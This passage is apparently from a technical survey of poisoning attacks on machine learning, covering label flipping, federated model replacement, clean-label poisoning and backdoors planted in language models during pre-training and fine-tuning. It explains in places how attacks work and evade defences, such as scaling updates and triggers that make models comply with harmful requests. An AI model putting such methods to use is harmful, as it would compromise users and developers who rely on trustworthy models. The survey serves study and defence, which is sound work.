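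The flips were also hard to detect from gradient length. Across the two datasets and two models, the attacker's gradients averaged 0.04% to 2.8% longer than honest ones, so a server that only clips or rejects long gradients would have missed them. This may depend on how confident the model is. In softmax regression on pictures of length one, a model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 produces a gradient of length 0.95 for any label. Once the model gives the right class a probability of 0.99, a correct label produces a gradient of length about 0.01 and a wrong one about 1.4. Checking individual examples could therefore work better late in training, though it would also flag pictures that honest people had mislabelled.

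Scaling the pictures helped the attack in another way, by keeping pictures with large pixel values from dominating the ranking. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi note that when these pictures dominate, the gap between optimised and random flips can narrow.

### More examples or more flips

The same number of wrong labels did more harm when the attacker could choose them from a larger pool. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi varied k and b separately on the simple task of telling the digits 0 and 1 apart. Raising k consistently made the attack more effective, but raising b made little difference to accuracy when k was small. They saw the same tendency in the tests with ten classes.

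For a single round under the mean, this follows from the proof. An attacker who may flip any five of 50 labels can always make the same flips as an attacker who holds only five of those examples, and can usually do better. The attacker with five examples has to flip all of them to use the same budget, including any that do little harm.

A low b also makes the attacker harder to catch. An operator who checks ten of a contributor's labels will find a wrong one immediately if the contributor has flipped them all, but will miss every flip about a third of the time if the contributor has flipped one in ten. The number of wrong labels in a dataset therefore only partly indicates the danger. A large annotation company that knows which few pictures to mislabel may do more damage than a small one that mislabels everything.

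### The comparison with Little is Enough

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also claim that label flips can do nearly as much harm as Little is Enough, a gradient attack that Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) designed to get past defences by making limited changes to many weights at once. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi trained the two-layer network on both datasets with the coordinate-wise median and with a trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest 10% of values. Under both rules, optimised flips reduced accuracy nearly as much as Little is Enough did, while random flips reduced it less.

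The result shows that two common robust aggregators do not reliably stop an attacker who only changes labels. It is much weaker evidence that such an attacker is nearly as dangerous as one who can send any update, because the comparison favoured the label flipper in at least two ways.

The two attackers may control different amounts of data. The researchers matched the share of flipped labels, kb, to the share of malicious clients in the gradient attack. At 5%, the gradient attacker controls five of 100 clients, and so 5% of the data. A label flipper with the same kb chooses from more than 5% of the data unless b is 100%, and the previous test showed that a wider choice helps the attacker. The paper's text does not give b for this comparison.

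The paper also does not explain how the flipped labels were spread over the clients, which greatly affects how well a robust aggregator works. In the gradient attack, each of the 100 clients held 16 examples per batch, 1,600 in all. If the label attack used the same batches, a 5% budget allowed 80 flips. These could all be in five clients' data, or there could be one in each of 80 clients' data. The median and the trimmed mean rely on most clients being honest, and in the second case most of the gradients they combine would be slightly poisoned.

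The gradient attack was also weaker than it could have been. Each malicious client took the honest mean and shifted every entry by three standard deviations against that entry's sign, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues tuned the strength of their attack to the aggregator. Lowering one submitted value can never raise the median or the trimmed mean, so an attacker who wants to push an entry down does no worse in that round by submitting a lower value.

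How much the fixed strength matters depends on the aggregator. If the honest values in an entry follow a bell curve, a value three standard deviations out already lies beyond nearly all of them, so a larger shift would barely move the median. A larger shift would move the trimmed mean once more than 10% of clients are malicious, as they were at seven of the nine levels tested. With 20 malicious clients in 100, the server discards ten of their values and averages the other ten with 70 honest ones. Raising the strength from 3 to 30 would move that average by a further 27 × 10/80, or about 3.4 standard deviations, and the attacker could raise the strength without limit. At these seven levels, label flips came close to a gradient attack that was weaker than it could have been.

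Both attackers had the same extensive information about the training. The label flipper needs the honest gradient of the whole batch, including other people's examples, and picks new labels in every round. An annotator normally labels each picture only once, before training begins. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker who cannot see the model could train a substitute on the data they control and choose label flips that harm the substitute. They expect this to work less well and did not test it.

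### Why the mean can be near-optimal and still fail

The optimised flips are consistent with Peng and colleagues' theorem favouring the mean on very uneven data, because the theorem's bound already covers the most harmful choice of labels. The flips show how much damage is possible within that bound.

The softmax regression in these experiments allows a rough estimate of how far flipped labels can move the gradient. Changing one label adds the picture's vector x to one row of that example's gradient and subtracts it from another, so if x has length one, the gradient changes by √2. Flipping a fraction kb of the batch therefore moves the mean gradient by at most √2·kb. If training settles, the poisoned gradient is zero, so the honest gradient has length at most √2·kb. The squared length is at most 2(kb)², the same form as the error Peng and colleagues derived for the mean.

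At kb = 5% the limit is 0.07, but a gradient that short does not mean that the model is accurate. With ten equally common classes and all weights at zero, the honest gradient in this setting is never longer than about 0.32, and it is much shorter if the average pictures of the classes look alike. Once kb reaches about 22%, the limit therefore no longer rules out a model that has learned nothing. Even if no aggregator can guarantee much more than this when honest workers' data differ greatly, the guarantee can still be weak.

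El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also gave every worker similar data, a case where the theory does not favour the mean. One would expect damage to a model trained with the mean on such data, given Peng and colleagues' own tests of softmax regression.

The harm under the median and the trimmed mean does not show that the mean would have been safer. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi note that their rule can be applied however the data are divided, but they tested only the uniform split. They expect robust aggregators to become less reliable when workers' data differ. Peng and colleagues tested very uneven splits, but only with simpler flips. Running the optimised flips on data with one class per worker would test the case for the mean harder than either study did.

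## Experiments: planting targeted errors and backdoors

The attackers in the last two sections wanted to lower a model's overall accuracy, and they needed to see its weights in every round. A contributor who submits data once, before training, and never sees the model has so far done little harm of that kind, but can quite reliably plant a single chosen error or a backdoor. How much an attacker gains from sending arbitrary updates therefore depends on the harm they want to do.

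### Replacing the shared model in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that one participant can replace the shared model with a backdoored one in a single round, an attack they called model replacement.

In their version of federated learning, n participants have signed up and the server picks m of them for each round. Each one trains the shared model G on local data and returns a local model Lᵢ. The server then computes

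G_new = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G),

where the sum runs over the m participants in the round and η is a step size that the server sets. The attacker trains a model X that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor, and wants G_new to equal X. When the shared model has nearly converged, the honest participants' changes roughly cancel one another, so the attacker can ignore them and solve (η/n)(L − G) = X − G. The answer is

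L = G + (n/η)(X − G).

The attacker multiplies its change to the model by n/η, which exactly undoes the server's division.

In an example with 100 participants and η = 1, one of the weights is 2.00 in the shared model and 2.30 in the attacker's. If the attacker submits 2.30, the server moves the weight by 0.30/100 = 0.003, to 2.003. If the attacker submits 2 + 100 × 0.30 = 32, the server moves it by 0.30, to 2.30. Nine honest participants whose changes add up to 0.05 move it another 0.0005, to 2.3005. The same happens to all the other weights, so the server ends up with almost exactly the attacker's model.

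This is Blanchard and colleagues' attack on averaging without the terms for the honest participants' updates, so the attacker doesn't need to see anyone else's update. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the scaling factor from round to round until the backdoor appears. The factor needed depends on how the server averages. If the server replaced the shared model with the plain mean of the ten local models in a round, a factor of ten would be enough.

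A submitted weight of 32 would stand out among values around 2 if the server could see it, but many federated systems protect participants' privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. To evade servers that do inspect individual updates, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained backdoored models with an extra penalty for looking unusual. They report that Krum made their attack stronger. Krum keeps only one submission, so if it selects the attacker's model, that model isn't averaged with the others.

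### The comparison with poisoned data in 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. The trigger for such a backdoor is already in the scene, so nobody has to edit a picture to set it off. In a second test, participants jointly trained a model to predict the next word, with 83,293 Reddit users standing in for phone owners. The attacker wanted the model to finish a certain sentence with a certain word, such as a brand name.

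When the server picked one attacker in one round, the shared model's accuracy on the backdoor task jumped to almost 100% and then slowly declined, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not drop. An attacker who trained on the same backdoor data but didn't scale up the resulting update failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

Unscaled poisoned updates worked when enough participants submitted them over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, data poisoners needed to control 20% of the participants to match an attacker who scaled updates and controlled 1%. In the word-prediction test, the scaled attack needed 0.01% of the participants (about eight) to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor. The paper's figures for the data poisoner disagree, with 0.5% (400 participants) in the introduction and 2.5% (about 2,000) in the results. Scaling therefore cut the share of participants needed by a factor of about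 20 on images and either 50 or 250 on words.

The 20-fold figure is about what the averaging formula predicts. An unscaled submission moves the shared model about 1% of the way towards the attacker's. A single poisoner among 100 participants takes part in about ten of the 100 rounds, and so moves the model at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of the distance. Twenty poisoners make about 200 submissions and could move it 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, of the distance if the honest participants did not pull it back.

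These ratios apply to the 2018 system, whose server took a plain average and accepted updates of any length. A server that clips long updates removes much of the advantage of sending arbitrary updates. The comparison also has flaws. The data poisoner used ordinary backdoor examples without trying to craft better ones, but the description of this baseline lets it change its step size and the number of passes over its data, which an attacker who can only contribute data could not do. The ratio also depends heavily on the backdoor behaviour. In another test, where the trigger was a small pattern of pixels added to any picture, poisoned data failed completely and model replacement still worked, though the attacker then needed 20,000 ordinary pictures to train a convincing model.

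The backdoor triggered by a striped wall lasted longer than the one triggered by green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the honest participants' pictures, and that honest updates therefore overwrite what the model has learned about them. Backdoors triggered by sentences that people often type also faded sooner than those triggered by rare sentences.

### One picture, chosen in advance

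An attacker who can only contribute data cannot scale up an update. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues studied such an attacker, who alters some training pictures once, before a victim trains a new network on them from scratch. The attacker knows the network's architecture but not its starting weights or the order in which it will process the examples. The attacker may alter only a small share of the pictures, usually less than 1%, and may change each colour value only slightly, typically by up to 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is clean-label poisoning, because the altered pictures still look normal and have the right labels.

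Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify one particular photograph of an otter as a dog. A person checking the labels would catch that photograph if it were labelled "dog", so the attacker alters real photographs of dogs instead. It works out the gradient that the mislabelled otter would produce, then makes small changes to the dog photographs until their combined gradient points in the same direction. A network that trains on the altered photographs also learns to classify the otter as a dog, without ever training on the otter photograph.

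Let v be the gradient of the loss on the error the attacker wants, and g the gradient of an ordinary training step. By the same reasoning as for label flips, the error becomes more likely whenever the inner product ⟨v, g⟩ is positive. Geiping and colleagues proved that training then ends at a stationary point of the attacker's loss if the two gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. Alignment is the hardest condition to guarantee, because the attacker can arrange it only at the weights of a model it has trained itself. In their measurements, however, the alignment stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. It was negative in an unpoisoned ResNet-18, so ordinary training worked against the error.

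The poison has to match the direction of v but not its length. Gradient lengths change so much during training that matching them everywhere would be hopeless.

An attempt succeeded if a newly trained network gave the chosen picture the chosen wrong label. The researchers tried ten random cases and trained eight networks for each. On CIFAR-10, 90% of the attempts on ResNet-18 succeeded when 1% of the training pictures (500 of 50,000) were altered by up to 16 levels. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the pictures altered by at most 8 levels.

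The attack was less reliable when the victim's model had a different architecture from the one used to craft the poison. On a separate CIFAR-10 benchmark, 1% of the pictures were altered by up to 8 levels. Poison crafted on a ResNet-18 fooled that architecture in 45% of cases but VGG11 in only 8%. Crafting the poison on six networks of three architectures raised the figure for VGG11 to 35%. Earlier attacks succeeded in 0% to 4% of cases on this benchmark. The researchers also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models by a method hidden from its users. In the one case they tried, the wrong label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them.

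Many operators randomly shift, crop and flip their images during training. This cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 33%, but the attacker raised it back to 91% by accounting for these changes when crafting the poison. Filters that look for outliers did little better than random guessing. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one example, did help, but getting the success rate below 15% reduced ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

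### Lowering accuracy with a single submission

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) studied a one-time poisoner who had more knowledge and could add more data, but aimed instead to lower accuracy on all test pictures. This attacker knew the training data, the architecture and the training procedure, and could add 3% to the training set. Lu, Kamath and Yu treated the attack as a game in which the poisoner moves first and the operator responds by training a model. They trained a second network to produce poisoned pictures in bulk rather than crafting them one at a time, which made it practical to attack full datasets. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with a simple label-flipping attack for comparison.

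| Dataset and model | No attack | Flipped labels | Crafted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 90.83 | 89.56 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 97.99 | 96.54 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 99.12 | 98.02 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 68.99 | 65.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 94.79 | 89.41 |

The crafted pictures lowered the accuracy of the MNIST models by one to three percentage points and that of the CIFAR-10 models by four to six. The drop in the last row doubled ResNet-18's error rate, from about 5% to about 11%. But the model remained useful, whereas attackers who sent arbitrary gradients reduced a network's accuracy to chance with 1% contamination.

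The 90% success rate and the 5.54-point loss of accuracy are not directly comparable. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so the indiscriminate attack's 5.54-point loss means 554 more errors. A targeted attack in *Witches' Brew* succeeds if it causes one error, on the picture that matters to the attacker.

MetaPoison, an older method tested in both studies, allows a closer comparison. Huang and colleagues designed it in 2020 for targeted attacks, and it simulates a few steps of the victim's training to predict the poison's effect. In tests by Geiping and colleagues, it made ResNet-18 misclassify the chosen picture in 42.5% of attempts with a budget of 1%. Lu and colleagues used it to reduce overall accuracy instead, and the same architecture lost 2.05 points with a budget of 3%. They attribute the weak result to the method's having been designed for another purpose. That explanation is reasonable,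 but their own attack, which was designed to reduce overall accuracy, also fell far short of causing a collapse.

Lu and colleagues also tested two earlier attacks on a two-digit version of MNIST and found that a fixed 3% share of poisoned data did less harm as the training set grew.

### Why a chosen error takes less force

An availability attacker wants the model to get wrong what honest examples teach it, so the attacker has to overcome the honest gradient. At 1% contamination, that takes a poisoned gradient 99 times as large as the honest one. A targeted attacker wants to change the model's behaviour on inputs that honest contributors rarely or never supply, so the honest gradient may barely counteract the attack.

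Logistic regression with two features shows the difference. The ordinary feature is 1 for examples of class 1 and −1 for examples of class 0. The trigger feature is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and no honest example contains the trigger. As before, each example contributes (p − y)x to the gradient for the weight on feature x, where p is the probability the model gives to class 1.

Start with an attacker who doesn't use the trigger. One per cent of the examples have an ordinary feature of −1 and the wrong label, 1. If q is the probability that the model gives to the right class on honest examples, each honest example pushes the ordinary weight up with a force of 1 − q and each poisoned one pushes it down with a force of q. Training settles where

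0.99(1 − q) = 0.01q,

which gives q = 0.99. The model still classifies every ordinary input correctly, with 99% confidence. The attacker would have to supply more than half of the examples to change that.

Now the attacker adds the trigger to the same poisoned examples. Every honest example has a trigger feature of 0, so it contributes nothing to the gradient for the trigger weight. If the ordinary weight has reached 3 and the trigger weight is still 0, the model gives a poisoned example's false label a probability of about 0.05. The mean gradient for the trigger weight is then 0.01 × (0.05 − 1), or about −0.0095. This gradient is small, but the honest examples don't offset it. With a step size of 1 and the ordinary weight held at 3, the trigger weight passes 3 after about 400 steps. From then on, the model assigns class 1 to any example of class 0 that bears the trigger. In the meantime,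 the poisoned examples also contribute a gradient of magnitude about 0.0095 for the ordinary weight, but the honest examples contribute one about five times as large in the opposite direction.

The example also suggests why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. Suppose a dataset of N examples contains k poisoned ones and the server trains on batches of B. One pass takes N/B steps, and poison makes up k/N of the average batch, so the total push on the trigger weight is proportional to

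(N/B) × (k/N) = k/B.

The size of the dataset cancels out, because ten times as much clean data dilutes the poison tenfold but also makes training ten times as long. This doesn't help an availability attacker, because the total push from honest contributions on the ordinary weight also grows tenfold.

A neural network uses most of the same weights for inputs with and without the trigger, so training on honest data can indirectly counteract a targeted attack. One example is the negative alignment that Geiping and colleagues measured in an unpoisoned network, where training on honest pictures of otters makes it harder to get the network to classify one otter as a dog. In federated learning, the backdoors that faded fastest were those closest to the honest participants' data. The power a targeted attacker needs therefore depends on how far the chosen behaviour is from anything the model learns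 from honest examples.

### A fixed number of documents

Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, so a person who publishes a web page may contribute training data without any contact with the developer. Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of documents. Shorter post-training stages then teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

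Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest experiments on poisoned pre-training up to that time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computing power, so bigger models got more text. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. In all, they trained 72 models, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through its training text.

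The documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Researchers call this a denial-of-service backdoor, but it isn't an availability attack in the sense used here, because the model works normally unless the phrase appears. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

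The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on this percentage, the attack would have needed more than 20 times as many documents on the largest model as on the smallest.

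This agrees with the logistic example, in which clean data dilute the poison but do not oppose it. Souly and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that larger models learn from fewer examples, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations. They also found that the number of poisoned samples isn't all that matters. When they packed many poisoned samples into the same batches, the model needed more of them, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. An attacker whose few documents are scattered through a huge collection would not have this problem.

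The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on the number of poisoned samples. They then poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo would comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. For Llama, the attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model.

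The attackers in these experiments had much less access than the one who crafted pictures in every round. They could not see the weights, submitted their documents once, and didn't optimise the text.

### Behaviour that no document contains

Searching the training text for the unwanted behaviour can miss such poison. In *Winter Soldier* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues planted behaviour that the training text never shows. They did this to help dataset owners find out whether somebody has trained a model on their data. The owner teaches the model a secret by training it to give a meaningless response to a meaningless prompt.

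The method applies gradient matching to text. The owner computes the gradient that the secret prompt and response would produce, then searches for other texts whose gradients point in the same direction, and publishes only those. Words can't change by small amounts the way pixel values can, so the search works with probabilities over possible tokens and picks actual tokens at the end.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights on 5 to 10 billion tokens. In one test on the 360-million-weight model, they crafted 32 texts of 512 tokens for each of four secrets and repeated the texts until they made up 0.003% of the training data, or about 150,000 tokens. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiments contained roughly three times as many. Poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the training data in all the main tests, and the models did about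 as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned ones.

The test for success was more lenient than for the gibberish backdoor. The researchers checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's most likely continuations, for instance its top 20. A random token from a vocabulary of 49,136 would be in the top 20 about once in 2,500 tries, so a few hits are strong evidence. For the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of doing as well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The model had almost certainly learned something from the poison, but this is far from showing that an attacker could plant a complicated and harmful behaviour in the same way.

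The attack also requires more of the attacker. Bouaziz and colleagues had to train their own language model to craft the poison, and they assumed that they knew the victim's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Poison crafted on one size of model did work on the others. The poisoned texts were close to gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality filter marked every one as low quality. Ordinary data cleaning would therefore probably have removed the poison, even though a search for the secret would find nothing.

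### Whether backdoors survive later training

A backdoor from pre-training threatens users only if it survives post-training. Souly and colleagues continued to train the German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though three test cases were too few to establish a rule. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, and the 2025 version of *Winter Soldier* leaves post-training to future work.

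Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training as inconclusive. In one set of experiments, with models of up to 7 billion weights, gibberish backdoors lasted through two common stages of post-training, but the larger models had trained on less text than is usual for their size. In another, backdoors lasted better in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them during pre-training.

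*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives more direct evidence for models that act as agents, in this case by writing command-line commands. The attacker poisons 0.1% of the pre-training data so that the model outputs a chosen payload in response to a trigger. The developer then trains the model in three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. One of the two ways of writing the poison planted a backdoor that survived all three stages in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, for both triggers tested. The other planted a much weaker backdoor.

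Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model, and they emitted the payload on at most 0.06% of prompts without a trigger. Post-training on clean data that never contain the trigger does little to remove the model's response to it, just as training on honest examples left the trigger weight unchanged in the logistic model. The German-switching backdoor did gradually fade, however, which shows that in a real network the response to the trigger is not completely separate from the rest of the model's behavior.

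The poisoned share in this experiment was also about 600 times the share that was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in the 13-billion-weight model. Placing a few hundred documents on the web is much easier than controlling a thousandth of the training data, and nobody has yet shown that a backdoor planted with so few documents survives realistic post-training.

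## Simulations at production scale: how many contributors an attacker would need

Most of the experiments so far gave the attacker a fixed share of the contributions, often between 1% and 20%. In a service with millions of users, an attacker first has to acquire that share. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) asked how large a share is realistic and simulated attacks at that level. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which uses federated learning in its phone keyboard, Gboard. The team concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences, but this conclusion depends heavily on the shares they assumed.

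### Eight combinations, two of them practical

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by aim, knowledge and capability. They study availability attacks, which reduce a model's overall accuracy, because a competitor might gain even if a rival's model lost only a few points. The rival might never notice, since it has no unpoisoned model to compare with. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that attackers can read the honest data on the devices they control, but not the data on other devices.

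This leaves three choices with two options each. The attacker changes updates or data, sees the current model or sees nothing of it, and poisons once before training or repeatedly during it. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss six of the eight combinations:

- Two involve changing updates without seeing the model. Anyone who controls the training software on a device also sees the model that the server sends to it.
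- Three involve seeing the model but changing only data, or acting only once. The server sends the current model only to the few devices it picks for each round, so an attacker would have to break into a great many devices to see it regularly. Such an attacker could do more harm by sending arbitrary updates throughout training.
- One involves changing data repeatedly without seeing the model. The attacker would learn nothing during training that could help to improve the poison.

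The two remaining attacks are data poisoning, prepared in advance by someone who never sees the model, and update poisoning, carried out during training by someone who sees the whole model.

The second item excludes the attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments, who sees the weights in every round but can submit only pictures. It assumes that anyone who can read the model on a device can also alter what the device sends. This is usually true of a hijacked phone, but it would not be if the operator required a cryptographic proof that each update came from real training, as Boudou and colleagues suggest.

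### The cost of controlling a device

An attacker who wants to alter updates must control the software on every device involved. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that the attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their built-in restrictions, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or hide malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware services and Android's checks for tampering, and might need engineers to keep up with changes to the target app. Someone with this much access could make money more directly through stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach 10% of devices through the target app would probably control the server too.

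An attacker can supply false data just by using the product. For example, they can type nonsense into a phone keyboard, and the unmodified app will train on it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore put the practical limit at about 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning. Earlier studies of availability attacks had assumed 20% to 50%, usually in systems of 50 to 100 participants. These limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are informed judgements rather than measurements of real attacks, because they came from surveys of the field and a discussion among specialists at a Google workshop.

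### The simulations

Companies do not publish the data from their federated systems, so Shejwalkar and colleagues used three public datasets and divided them unevenly among many simulated participants.

| Dataset | Task | Participants | Picked per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Handwritten letters and digits, 62 classes | 34,000 | 50 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour pictures, 10 classes | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
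| Purchase | Shopping records, 100 classes | 5,000 | 25 | 500 |

The data poisoners flipped labels, either by a fixed rule or by choosing the label to which a substitute model gave the lowest probability. They also pooled their data and added noisy copies until each of them held 20,000 to 50,000 examples. A device with more examples takes more training steps, so its update is larger in magnitude. The update poisoners trained the model to increase its loss. Under plain averaging, they then multiplied the resulting update by a factor such as 10²⁰.

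The table gives the best accuracy under plain averaging, in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Update poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The study doesn't settle which attack did more harm on FEMNIST. In the figures above, which come from the paper's introduction, update poisoners did more harm with a tenth of the participants. But the results section reports a larger loss from data poisoning on FEMNIST, about 5 points compared with about 2 from update poisoning. *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023) repeats the figures from the results section. The CIFAR-10 figure for update poisoning is also odd, because 0.01% of 1,000 participants is a tenth of a participant. The general finding that losses at these shares were about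 10 points or less is safer to rely on than any single number.

With a robust rule, the losses were at most 1 point. The rules tested were Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ and then takes the mean. In most settings, the loss stayed below 1 point even when 1% of participants were malicious. In a longer test, 0.1% of participants sent malicious updates over 5,000 rounds. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points.

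Norm bounding has the practical advantage of needing about as much computation as taking the mean, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates. A production system may pick up to 5,000 participants per round, which makes about 12.5 million pairs, and each update may contain millions of numbers.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also recommend limiting how many examples each participant can train on. Honest participants held about 20 examples each on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, while the data poisoners in the main tests had roughly a thousand times as many. When the researchers limited poisoners to 100 times the honest average, data poisoning had a negligible effect on the robust rules. They call the remaining harm under plain averaging negligible in one passage and dependent on the dataset in another. The app can enforce this limit on people who contribute only data, because they cannot change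 the app.

### Why plain averaging looked safe

Shejwalkar and colleagues say their results contradict earlier claims that one malicious participant can prevent a model from learning under plain averaging. Blanchard and colleagues' proof still holds, but it applies only to rounds in which the attacker takes part, which were few in these simulations.

On FEMNIST, with 0.01% of participants compromised, a round of 50 participants includes 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 attackers on average, or one every 200 rounds. A 500-round run has about a 92% chance of including at least one. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the model stops learning as soon as the server picks an update poisoner. However, they score each run by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so a model that learns well for 200 rounds and is then ruined still gets a good score.

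The small losses under plain averaging are therefore evidence that a good model exists at some point during training. An operator who saved the weights regularly could return to that model, and would be very unlikely to miss an update multiplied by 10²⁰. But the score does not show that training could continue or that the final model would be usable.

### A service with ten million users

Attackers were rare in the simulations partly because the rounds were small. Suppose instead that a keyboard app has ten million users and the server picks 5,000 of them for each round. An attacker who controls 0.01% of the users has 1,000 phones, which would cost $25,000 at $25 each, before any engineering work. Each round would include an average of 0.5 of the attacker's phones, and about 39% of rounds would include at least one. Under plain averaging, the attacker would probably ruin the model within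 the first few rounds.

Norm bounding does not depend on this kind of luck, because attackers send 0.01% of the updates on average whatever the size of the round, and no update is longer than τ. If honest updates largely cancel one another, so that their mean has length 0.01τ, the attackers add at most 0.0001τ to the average step, about 1% of the honest contribution. If they instead controlled 10% of participants, they could add 0.1τ, about eleven times the honest contribution of 0.009τ.

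An attacker would need two million phones, at a cost of $50 million, to control 20% of this service's users, the share many earlier studies assumed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that controlling 25% of Gboard's installations, which number about a billion, would take 250 million devices. The argument that such attacks are too expensive is convincing at this scale.

It is weaker for smaller services, because the same money buys a larger share. An attacker with 1,000 phones would make up 0.01% of a service with ten million other users, about 1% of one with 100,000, and about 9% of one with 10,000. A limit of 0.01% therefore cannot be right for every system.

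### Fake accounts and small systems

The cost argument also depends on participants being real. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems can keep out fake accounts, and say that an operator who cannot do so should fix that before deploying federated learning. Yet they cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. Facebook caught those accounts, but their number suggests that they are cheap to create.

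Where an operator doesn't check devices, fake participants also remove most of the difference in difficulty between sending arbitrary updates and only contributing data. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes how an attacker can run many simulated Android phones on one computer. The attacker fully controls each simulated phone and can make it send any update, without breaking into anyone else's device.

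Some systems have very few participants. If 20 hospitals train a model together, one dishonest hospital is 5% of the participants, 500 times the limit assumed for update poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that banks and hospitals have contracts and professionally maintained software, and that tampering would expose the culprit to legal action. They therefore consider only data poisoning by the institutions' own customers or patients. In simulations with 50 institutions, this poisoning had a negligible effect, whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. The argument is reasonable for banks, but a volunteer project with 50 anonymous participants would lack the contracts and professional staff.

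Arbitrary updates can be relevant even where nobody can send them, because the equivalence theorem shows that enough crafted data can do the same harm in some personalised systems. Limiting each participant's data weakens this argument, but it is less clear that data poisoning would still do little damage if the data were better crafted. The simulated poisoners relied on flipped labels and noisy copies, whereas in Bouaziz and colleagues' tests, the attacker who made the pictures that caused networks to collapse could see the weights.

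The results also do not extend to backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a federated system with leading defences. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, attackers who scaled up their updates needed to control only 0.01% of participants, the same share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

### A few real devices and many fake ones

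Fake participants have a weakness: they hold no real data, so the attacker doesn't know what an honest update looks like. Mozaffari and colleagues designed an attacker who gets around this by breaking into a handful of real devices:

1. Copy the data from the compromised devices.
2. Train an image generator on those data and use it to make new pictures.
3. Distribute the new pictures among simulated participants and compute the updates that honest training would produce.
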